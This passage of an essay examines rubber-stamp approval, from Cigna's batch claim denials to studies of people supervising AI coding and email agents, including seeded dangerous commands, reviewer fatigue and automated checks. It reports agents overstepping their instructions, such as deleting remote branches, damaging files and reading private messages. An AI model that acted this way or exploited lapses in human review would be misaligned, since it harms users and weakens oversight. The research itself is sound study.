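Most people who approve decisions in bulk do civilian work. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) examines the work of doctors employed by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The investigation, published jointly by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For certain tests and procedures, Cigna had a list of the diagnoses that would justify payment. The system compared each claim with the list and put those that did not match into batches for a company doctor to deny.

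Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said it took ten seconds to do fifty.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The doctor looked at a batch and pressed a button, so the average does not mean that each patient got a second of attention. Fifty claims in ten seconds is a fifth of a second each, which is too fast to read anything. A patient's file could not affect the result if nobody opened it, so this comes closer to pure ritual approval than anything the officers described in Gaza.

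Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment to doctors for common and fairly cheap procedures. The review takes place after treatment, so, according to Cigna, a denial doesn't stop anyone from receiving care.

The last point lowers the stakes, since a patient who receives an unexpected bill can appeal and is far better off than a family under a bomb. A more interesting defence than the one Cigna gave is that, if a missing diagnosis code settles whether the insurer must pay, the claims in a batch are alike in the only respect that matters, and judging them together is no worse than letting an agent reformat 500 files at once. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could have let the software deny the claims openly. The signature suggests to patients and regulators that someone with medical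 training has considered whether the treatment was necessary, which depends on the patient as well as the code.

Cigna refused to pay about $350 for a vitamin D test that a physician had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, who is also a doctor. He appealed until an outside reviewer decided that the test had been necessary. But when Cigna considered adding another test to the system, its staff expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. The doctors who signed the batches would therefore have learned very little about their mistakes, even if someone had told them about every successful appeal.

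Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the doctors had worked as ProPublica described or that Cigna had broken the law.

### Pressure for output

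The reviewers in the last of these cases were trained professionals working in an office in peacetime. The best explanations of why more of them didn't slow down come from people who describe what their employers rewarded.

Abraham's sources said that commanders constantly pressed them for more targets and shouted when they ran short. The army used up its target lists quickly, so an officer who rejected a doubtful name made the shortage worse. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer had adopted the army's goal of keeping up the rate of strikes, as Bandura would expect of someone with a strong sense of duty to superiors.

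The pressure before Minab was more ordinary. In CNN's account, the commanders did not want to delay the target lists while analysts rechecked them. In a war that opened with 1,000 strikes, everyone above them would have noticed a delay, but no one would have noticed an outdated entry unless it turned out to matter.

In a second ProPublica investigation, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported on Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed cases that nurses had prepared. Unlike the PxDx batches, these cases called for individual decisions. Day said that she checked the nurses' work because it contained errors, that the company tracked how quickly its doctors got through cases, and that her managers threatened to dismiss her for being slow. Cigna responded that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

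Day's account is valuable because it separates the freedom to refuse an item from the freedom to take time over it. Nobody told her to deny any particular claim. But a reviewer who may reject anything and must finish a set number of cases by five o'clock can refuse only the cases whose faults she sees at a glance. An organisation can therefore sincerely deny that it ever pressed anyone to approve a bad decision.

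The three cases compare as follows.

| | Lavender | Maven and Minab | Cigna's PxDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Unknown | 1.2 seconds on average, by company documents |
| Access to evidence | Raw intelligence existed, but officers had no duty to examine it | The target database was out of date, and the analyst's remark was in a separate tool | Medical records existed, but doctors did not open them |
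| Freedom to refuse | Officers could drop a name, chiefly if it was a woman's | Commanders could have waited for fresh checks | Unclear, since doctors signed whole batches |
| Pressure for output | Commanders demanded more targets | A rush to supply targets at the start of the war | A process built for speed and savings |

Lack of time seems common to these cases, but they differ more clearly in the evidence the reviewer could check, as the row on evidence shows. With ten free minutes, a Cigna doctor could have opened the patient's file and learned something. An officer in Gaza with the authority to request the raw intelligence could presumably have learned something from it too. A reviewer of the Minab target could have used that time well only by distrusting the official record, which is a lot to expect of someone whose organisation treats that record as authoritative.

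None of the accounts gives a number for refusals. This is a serious gap because refusal is the easiest part of moral engagement to record. Some of Campo's aircrew hid their refusals. An intelligence officer could have done the same, perhaps by leaving a name at the bottom of the pile, and journalists would probably not have heard about it.

### Why the cases can't isolate volume

Testimony is useful for revealing an organisation's unpublished rules and expectations. No laboratory experiment could have shown that an army let its officers skip the raw intelligence, or that commanders went ahead despite warnings in their own databases. Insiders can also describe how a decision felt, at least as they remember it.

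People's memory for details is unreliable, as when people misremembered how many insects they had killed. The officers in Gaza also had reasons to shape their accounts. Someone who regrets a strike may exaggerate how careless the process was to condemn it, or may emphasise the role of the machine and the commanders to feel less guilty. Fortune could not verify the claims. The six sources support one another on the main points, but they all came forward to one journalist, and officers who thought the reviews were careful had less reason to seek him out.

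Leaked documents avoid some of these problems. Cigna's figures cover hundreds of thousands of claims and don't depend on anybody's memory. But they record only how long doctors spent, not what they thought. That hardly matters when the average is 1.2 seconds, because no doctor, however skilled, could judge a patient in that time. An average of two minutes would have been much harder to interpret.

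Journalists also start from cases where harm occurred. They investigated Minab because a school full of children was hit, and they have no comparable reason to study the thousands of other target reviews in the same war. There may be an office that approves 5,000 recommendations a week with great care, but that wouldn't be newsworthy. These investigations can therefore show that mass approval sometimes becomes a formality, but not how often.

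The effect of volume is the hardest to isolate because other conditions changed as volume rose. In Gaza, the long target list came with looser rules, a grieving army and commanders who wanted more targets. The Iran campaign combined 1,000 strikes in a day with a depleted civilian-protection staff and databases that had been going out of date for a decade. At Cigna, the software presented claims in batches, so a doctor could deny fifty with about as much effort as one. If the same doctor had received ten claims a day through the same software, she might have opened all ten files, or she might still have denied them all at once without opening any.

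Records that the organisations already hold could help show whether the length of the list explains the quick approvals. An army could compare how long the same officer, under the same orders, spent on each name on busy and quiet days, and have a separate team examine a random sample of approvals from both. If the officer spent 20 seconds on each name even when only five were waiting, the rules or the low value placed on the targets would be a better explanation than the length of the list. Cigna could make the same comparison with claims, provided it had a sample independently reviewed rather than relying on the roughly 5% of patients who appeal.

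## Usage records and tests of people supervising AI agents

Companies that make AI agents have the kind of record those investigations lack. Their software logs each request an agent makes and how the user answers, so refusals are easy to count. Researchers have also planted faults in agents' work to see whether people catch them.

### Prompts and plans

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the user can allow it once, tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuse. Some agents also write a plan before they start, which the user accepts or rejects as a whole.

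Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. Perhaps people think harder about the larger choice. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Someone who has just agreed to a plan also has some reason to approve its steps with less scrutiny.

The contrast between plans and prompts is smaller than their refusal rates suggest, because one plan can lead to dozens of prompts. If users refuse 3% of prompts, thirteen prompts produce an average of 0.39 refusals, the same as one plan, and fifty produce 1.5. On a long task, users may therefore refuse more often at the prompts than at the plan. Users also probably reject many plans because they prefer a different technical approach, and those rejections are weak evidence about moral judgement.

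Reviewing an agent's plan instead of each action is safe only if the plan reveals any harm. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent searched the copies on a remote server and tried to delete every branch that matched a pattern. Most people would approve a plan to tidy up old branches, but only the command showed that the deletion would reach beyond the user's own machine.

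Even the command may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not tell the user what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval. (Some reports involved both problems.)

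Automatic approval is common. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore describes only the prompts that users still received. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners said their scrutiny depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

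Developers also supervise agents in ways that a log of prompts doesn't record. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A developer who clicks through every prompt without reading it might still read all the code at the end.

Carefully reviewing the finished code would not make up for careless approvals, because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in that code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about how they reviewed code and how they approved actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was not statistically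 significant. These are self-reports, but careful reviewers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. Many developers seem to choose to focus on the code rather than the actions that produced it.

### One dangerous command

To test approvals directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, the approval was recorded but had no other effect.

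143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check that now screens Claude Code's actions blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
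|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, which may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. If the number of prompts causes the decline, it will happen sooner when a person supervises more agents. At six requests an hour each, one agent takes more than eight hours to send 50 requests, while forty agents take twelve and a half minutes.

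This decline is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Random timing would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command. With one command per person, it's also impossible to tell whether one tester in seven was reliably careful or every tester was careful about one time in seven.

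The setting was also artificial. Testers had no files of their own to lose and no customers to harm, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved would matter. Developers at work might take more care. But developers also have deadlines, and the testers should have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it benefits when customers let agents run for longer, and it published the test in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default. The post doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the same sessions, so readers can't rule out that the check scored well partly by blocking too much. An earlier Anthropic evaluation partly addresses this concern, since the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by agents working for the company's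 staff. The check also missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

These problems make the exact gap between people and the automated check uncertain, but 13.6% still doesn't suggest careful review. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

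### What approval logs would have missed

A log of approvals would have been almost useless for finding this weakness. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that two reviewers each refuse 2.9% of harmless prompts. If the first refuses dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did and the second as often as the automated check, the formula given earlier yields approval rates of 97.09% and 97.01%. To detect that difference reliably, an employer would need roughly 800,000 prompts from each reviewer. At 240 prompts an hour, each reviewer would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Planting ten dangerous commands among each reviewer's prompts would usually be enough, since the first reviewer would refuse one or two of them and the second about nine. However, such a test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

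### Reviewers who approve more over time

After finishing a task, an agent may submit its code as a "pull request", a proposed change that a human reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked how these reviews changed as people gained experience. The study covered 11,429 reviews on popular open-source projects over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents.

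Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In their second half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and 20% did not change.

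In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had not become more lenient about all code, so something had changed about agents' code or how people reviewed it.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. The main rival explanation is that agents improved and reviewers learned to trust them. The comparison with human-written code is consistent with both, because either would raise approval of agents' code but not of human-written code.

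The first of the researchers' three arguments against the rival explanation concerns timing. If better agents were the cause, approval should rise with the date, regardless of a reviewer's experience. In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are difficult to separate for any one reviewer.

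Their second argument is that people who reviewed several agents' work became more lenient towards three of them by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). An improvement in just one agent wouldn't produce this pattern, but improvements in all three would, and all of the main agents in the study received updates in 2025.

The argument from comments is the most direct but also doubtful. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before, and so would leave as many comments. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so if the code got better, even a reviewer who read every line would write less. Reading less closely could also be a rational response to better code, just as a manager checks an experienced employee's work less often than a new one's.

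Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. They show that reviewers became more willing to approve agents' work and said less about it, but not that this let more faults through. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved fewer than half of the pull requests, so the evidence doesn't show ritual approval. Planting the same faulty code early and late in a reviewer's experience would test whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved.

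The typical wait between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that workload may matter. Requests were probably waiting in a longer queue, rather than being read for all that time, and the queue might have put pressure on reviewers to get through each one quickly.

### Checking without catching

A drop in comments would matter less if people who checked an agent's work usually found its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

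Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nor had they skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory tests, such as running the code again or asking the agent to check its work. The researchers traced what happened next:

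| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |

The other two successful fixes came from less targeted checks. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on their screen and did not recognise it. Similarly, with the circuit boards, students uncovered the faulty component but missed the fault. The failure here is more worrying because these participants had produced the evidence themselves.

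Some measures did track success. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants were more likely to have caught the defect when they rated themselves as more thorough than usual. Typing, cursor movement, and heart rate were unrelated to whether they caught it, so an employer who judges supervisors' diligence by their clicks might reward the wrong people.

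Visible failures made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that a single success can restore complacency. Participants improved with practice, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier code had performed.

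Passi and Singh saw a similar problem among specialists. In the computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, researchers had agents label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher could check the analysis quickly by looking at a graph of the left and right legs' positions. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the lines on the graph did not alternate, something had gone wrong.

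That check can't detect labels that are all shifted by one frame. One of the two programming languages the agents used numbers video frames from zero, and the other from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can cause the shift. The code runs without errors, the lines still alternate and the graph looks right. Even a researcher who examines every graph will miss the shift unless she knows to look for it.

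Members of the same laboratory caught the agent that had used one fly to represent the whole group because they had a standard for the method, which was to average each fly's speed first and then average those speeds across flies. Moral faults can also lie in the method. If an agent finds a colleague's phone number by reading her private messages, the number may be correct, and a supervisor who checks only the number has no reason to object.

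### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of real use, provides the best evidence that experience doesn't simply make people passive. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

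Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Interruptions are better evidence of attention than approvals, because people can click "approve" by reflex but usually have to notice something about a running process before they interrupt it.

The rise also has less flattering explanations. New users can refuse an action at the prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off can only interrupt the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, in which case experienced users may not stop the agent more often overall. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected and may have supervised more actively from the beginning.

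The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but it rises by only four percentage points, and 91% of experienced users' turns still run without interruption. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading about the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may have been appropriate, since there was less to correct.

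These results don't contradict the seeded test. Anthropic's testers had to answer a stream of prompts, whereas experienced users could choose when to step in, and people might be better at the second task. Nobody has yet planted a dangerous action in the middle of an experienced user's automatic session to see whether she stops it. Whether she would probably depends on how many agents she is running. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a developer who can watch most of what one agent does would miss most turns completely if she ran forty.

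### Technical faults and harm to other people

Most of this vigilance seems to be technical, judging by the reasons people gave for stepping in. In Anthropic's February study, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists concerns harm to another person. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

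Technical vigilance can protect people whatever its motive, but a supervisor who has only technical vigilance might approve a technically sound action that wrongs someone. Anthropic did not report why the 143 testers refused, so their refusals can't be taken as evidence of moral judgement. The automated check's 89% doesn't measure moral judgement either, because the check looks mainly for destructive or unauthorised actions, and a user can authorise an action that wrongs someone else.

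Dissanayake and colleagues included one fault with identifiable victims. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so members would have owed money that they had already been repaid or credited. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, the highest rate for any task. That rate may not reflect concern for the members, because the fault was also easy to expose by testing a charge with an equal refund, and the researchers didn't measure what participants thought about the people affected. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that this was a reason to put in less effort.

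A study of everyday tasks comes closer to testing moral judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action in response to prompts with plain-language descriptions.

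| Action nobody had requested | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Overall, this group stopped about 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. Nearly everyone allowed the harmless phone call, and about four in five refused the public post, so their approvals depended on the content of the action and were not ritual.

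They may have done better because they read descriptions of consequences instead of computer commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved suspicion. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most. A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already approved the other actions. This group approved slightly more of the unrequested actions (46% compared with 40%), so cutting an already small number of prompts did not make people noticeably more careful.

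A third group set rules in advance and mostly told the assistant to ask them each time. When it did, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. The group also answered only the requests that their own rules required the assistant to make.

Most of the potential harm in Yan's study would have fallen on the user, who might lose money or privacy. The private messages are an exception, since other people wrote some of them and might not want an assistant to read them. The study doesn't show whether participants refused for those people's sake or their own. Testing an action that benefits the user and harms only a third person would separate the two motives.

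Wu and colleagues' survey of developers provides the most direct evidence about people whose mistakes could hurt others. Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't.

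Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems may also have a stricter standard for close review, and so admit more readily that they fall short of it. Or they may rely on later checks. Someone who writes software for a medical device may expect other people to test it thoroughly before it reaches a patient, and so feel that her approval of one command matters less. That would be the kind of diffusion of responsibility Darley and Latané described, even though only she saw the prompt.

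## Proposals for keeping human judgement real when agents are many

Among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, those who knew about the risks of agents approved more actions carelessly than those who didn't, so telling supervisors to take more care is unlikely to help much. Most proposals instead try to change the supervisor's job.

### Spending limited attention

Suppose software ranks everything a supervisor's agents want to do by risk, and the riskiest tenth of actions contains 80% of the dangerous ones. If she reviews only that tenth, she stays fresh and catches 60% of the dangers she sees. She therefore stops

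0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

of all dangers. If she reviews everything, every danger passes in front of her, but she is so tired that she catches only 10%. These numbers are invented. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* has the same general result, but it assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show how soon real ones reach the point where more review makes a system less safe.

With these catch rates, selective review is better whenever the tenth ranked riskiest contains more than a sixth of the dangers. A tenth chosen at random would contain a tenth of them, so even a mediocre ranking would be enough.

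But the ranking has to work for every kind of danger. Suppose it is good at spotting destructive commands but no better than chance at spotting emails that betray a confidence. Only a tenth of those emails would reach the supervisor, and she would stop 6% of the total, compared with 10% if she had wearily reviewed everything. If such emails are a small share of all dangers, the overall share of dangers stopped would still look much better.

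The gain also depends on how overloaded the supervisor already was. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, cutting prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably more careful.

### Rules set before the agents act

In anticipatory oversight, the supervisor sets the rules before the agents act. Baum and colleagues call the full set, including the conditions for calling in a person, a "normative agenda". For the research group leader and her email agent, it might contain:

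- **Purposes:** answer routine mail and keep her calendar workable.
- **Boundaries:** the agent may decline meetings, but may not forward unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations:** her duty to mentor students counts heavily when the other rules don't settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** the agent must ask her when it is uncertain, or when a request is unlike any it has handled.

Suppose she forgets to write down the duty to mentor. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the free slots. In one week the agent declines 12 of 20 requests from students and 6 of 40 from everyone else (again, invented figures). Each refusal has a good reason, and she would probably have approved all 18 refusals if the agent had asked her. She sees the problem only when she sorts the whole week's refusals by who was asking.

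At that point she discovers a commitment she held but had never stated. She gives supervision priority over interviews and tells the agent to ask before turning the same student away twice. Baum and colleagues expect most agendas to develop this way, through repeated rounds of setting rules, letting the agent run and inspecting what it did.

This deals with cumulative harm better than approving each item does, but inspection finds the harm late. Twelve students missed a meeting before she changed the rules, which is tolerable, but a similar delay would be unacceptable with an armed drone. Where harm is irreversible, the boundaries have to be strict from the start.

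Baum and colleagues also set conditions for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, compare the agent's record with it, and change it quickly. They think current agents probably don't meet these conditions. If so, they conclude, organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

Supervisors have time to weigh competing claims when they write rules, but not when they face 240 requests an hour. Van Diggelen and colleagues likewise recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. But the supervisor then depends on inspection to notice anything the rules missed, and at half an hour a week per research group, inspecting fifty groups would take 25 hours a week. Baum and colleagues leave open how well inspection scales and when inspectors stop paying attention,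 so reading logs might overload a supervisor just as approving requests did.

Their account is philosophical and they did not test it on people. The closest experiment is discouraging, because Yan's participants who wrote rules beforehand still approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. But the experiment covered only one simulated day, which is too short to show what weeks of inspection and revision might achieve.

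### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the group leader's rules were reasonable and she inspected the logs carefully, but the agent exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody had foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it, meaning that the person whose draft was exposed can demand an explanation from her. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

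The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view, arguing that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the group leader had that opportunity, because she could have taken precautions against leaks when she set up the agent.

The reply is convincing for someone who writes her own rules. It is much weaker for an employee who receives fifty agents with fixed settings and a full queue, since the employer had most of the opportunity to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the employer should answer for the harm. Baum and colleagues accept that several parties can each be fully answerable, but they don't extend their account to cases where several people share the oversight or the overseer is an institution, as in many real deployments.

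Moral luck raises another difficulty. Two group leaders write identical rules with equal care. One leader's agent declines a meeting with a student who was about to drop out, while the other's never receives such a request. Only the first leader has to explain herself, although she did nothing worse. Baum and colleagues admit that their account does not remove luck, which now determines whether a person's rules anticipated the cases that came up. They regard some exposure to luck as part of having a role at all.

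That is acceptable if having to explain oneself does a person little harm. In many organisations, though, someone who has to explain is already likely to be blamed, as Elish's operators were. An employer could reduce the unfairness by asking both leaders to explain their rules every few months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

The objection about the illusion of control is harder to answer. An agenda, an inspection schedule and a history of revisions all look like control even if nobody reads them. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their safeguards make it easier to identify but do not prevent it. The supervisor's impression of being in control is a poor guide to whether the control is real, since people in the delivery-drone experiment felt more responsible for a crash when they had more options, even though none of the options helped.

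A better check follows from the definition of ritual approval. An employer could give the supervisor a log of an invented week in which the agent turned away mostly students. If she signs it off, she would probably have signed off the real one too.

### Changing the supervisor's job

Other remedies leave a person approving things but change the conditions in which she does it.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
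|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans instead of steps | Too many decisions | Users reject plans far more often than single steps, for unknown reasons |
| Seeded tests | Approval logs hide inattention | Tested as a measurement, with less evidence that they keep people alert |
| Rotation | Fatigue | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Separate reviewers | Pressure to approve | Suggested by investigations of bulk approval |
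| Limits on span | Too little time and knowledge | Trials with vehicles measured delays and accuracy, not moral judgement |
| Showing who may be harmed | Moral distance | Indirect and mixed |

Reviewing a plan protects people only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Software could make that assumption safer by stopping the agent whenever it departs from the plan. The plan would also need to list whose data, money or messages the agent will touch, or reviewers will keep rejecting plans mainly for technical reasons.

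Seeded tests might improve reviewers' work as well as measure their attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed more hidden defects after they had seen how their earlier code performed, although practice may explain some of the improvement. An employer who plants only dangerous commands will train reviewers to look for those, so some planted items should be technically sound but morally wrong. The employer should also count the harmless items that reviewers wrongly refuse, because a reviewer who fears the tests can pass them by refusing everything unusual. If most reviewers start to miss planted items, the review queue is the most likely cause.

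Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. They draw on earlier research on automation and report no trial of their own. Rotation would be hard to time. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and forty agents can produce that many in under 13 minutes. If the number of prompts caused that decline, changing reviewers every hour would be much too late, but reviewers who changed every ten minutes would not know the background to what they were reviewing. Rotation therefore suits a queue of similar items better than the correspondence of fifty research groups.

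They also propose deliberate friction. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. Software could require the supervisor to write a reason before she approves an irreversible action, which would also leave evidence of what she considered before she knew the result. It would have to require this rarely, because someone who must give 240 reasons an hour will paste the same one each time.

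Mitchell and colleagues point out that most people who oversee an agent are also using it to get something done. If they refuse an action, their own work will be late. A separate reviewer with no deadline of her own would be freer to refuse, unlike the Cigna doctor whose managers threatened to dismiss her for slowness. But a separate reviewer knows less about the task and isn't affected by delay, so she may refuse too much. If the user can also refuse actions, each may rely on the other to do it. It would be better to give one of them sole authority over each kind of action.

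A limit on how many agents one person oversees is simple to state but easy to get wrong. Suppose each review takes one minute plus 15 seconds of reorientation, as in the earlier example, and the reviewer should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the threshold from the vehicle studies. If each agent sends six requests an hour, she can oversee five agents, because a sixth would take her to 75%. An employer could respect that limit and still overload her by giving each agent more work, so a cap on requests per hour would protect her better than a cap on agents. Neither cap would help much if every agent worked for different people under different rules.

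A request can show who may be harmed by saying "tell a journalist why this student left the project" instead of "send reply 14". Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of this kind and stopped most of the actions they had not requested. But high-definition video made no apparent difference to how drone crews reacted to killing, and a live picture of the ladybugs did not cancel the effect of distance. Researchers could test whether this helps fairly easily, by showing people the same harmful request with and without a mention of the person it affects. A program other than the agent should write the description, because an agent that has overlooked a harm will leave it out of its own request.

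### When software catches more than people do

Automated screening creates a dilemma for anyone who wants people to keep judging what agents do. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so anyone whose records those commands would have deleted should prefer the check.

But the supervisor with forty agents received about two harmful requests in a working day. If a check removes 89% of them first, as Anthropic's did, she sees one about every 38 hours, after some 9,000 harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so she is least ready when she has to step in. The students who inspected circuit boards after a nearly faultless robot had the same problem on a small scale.

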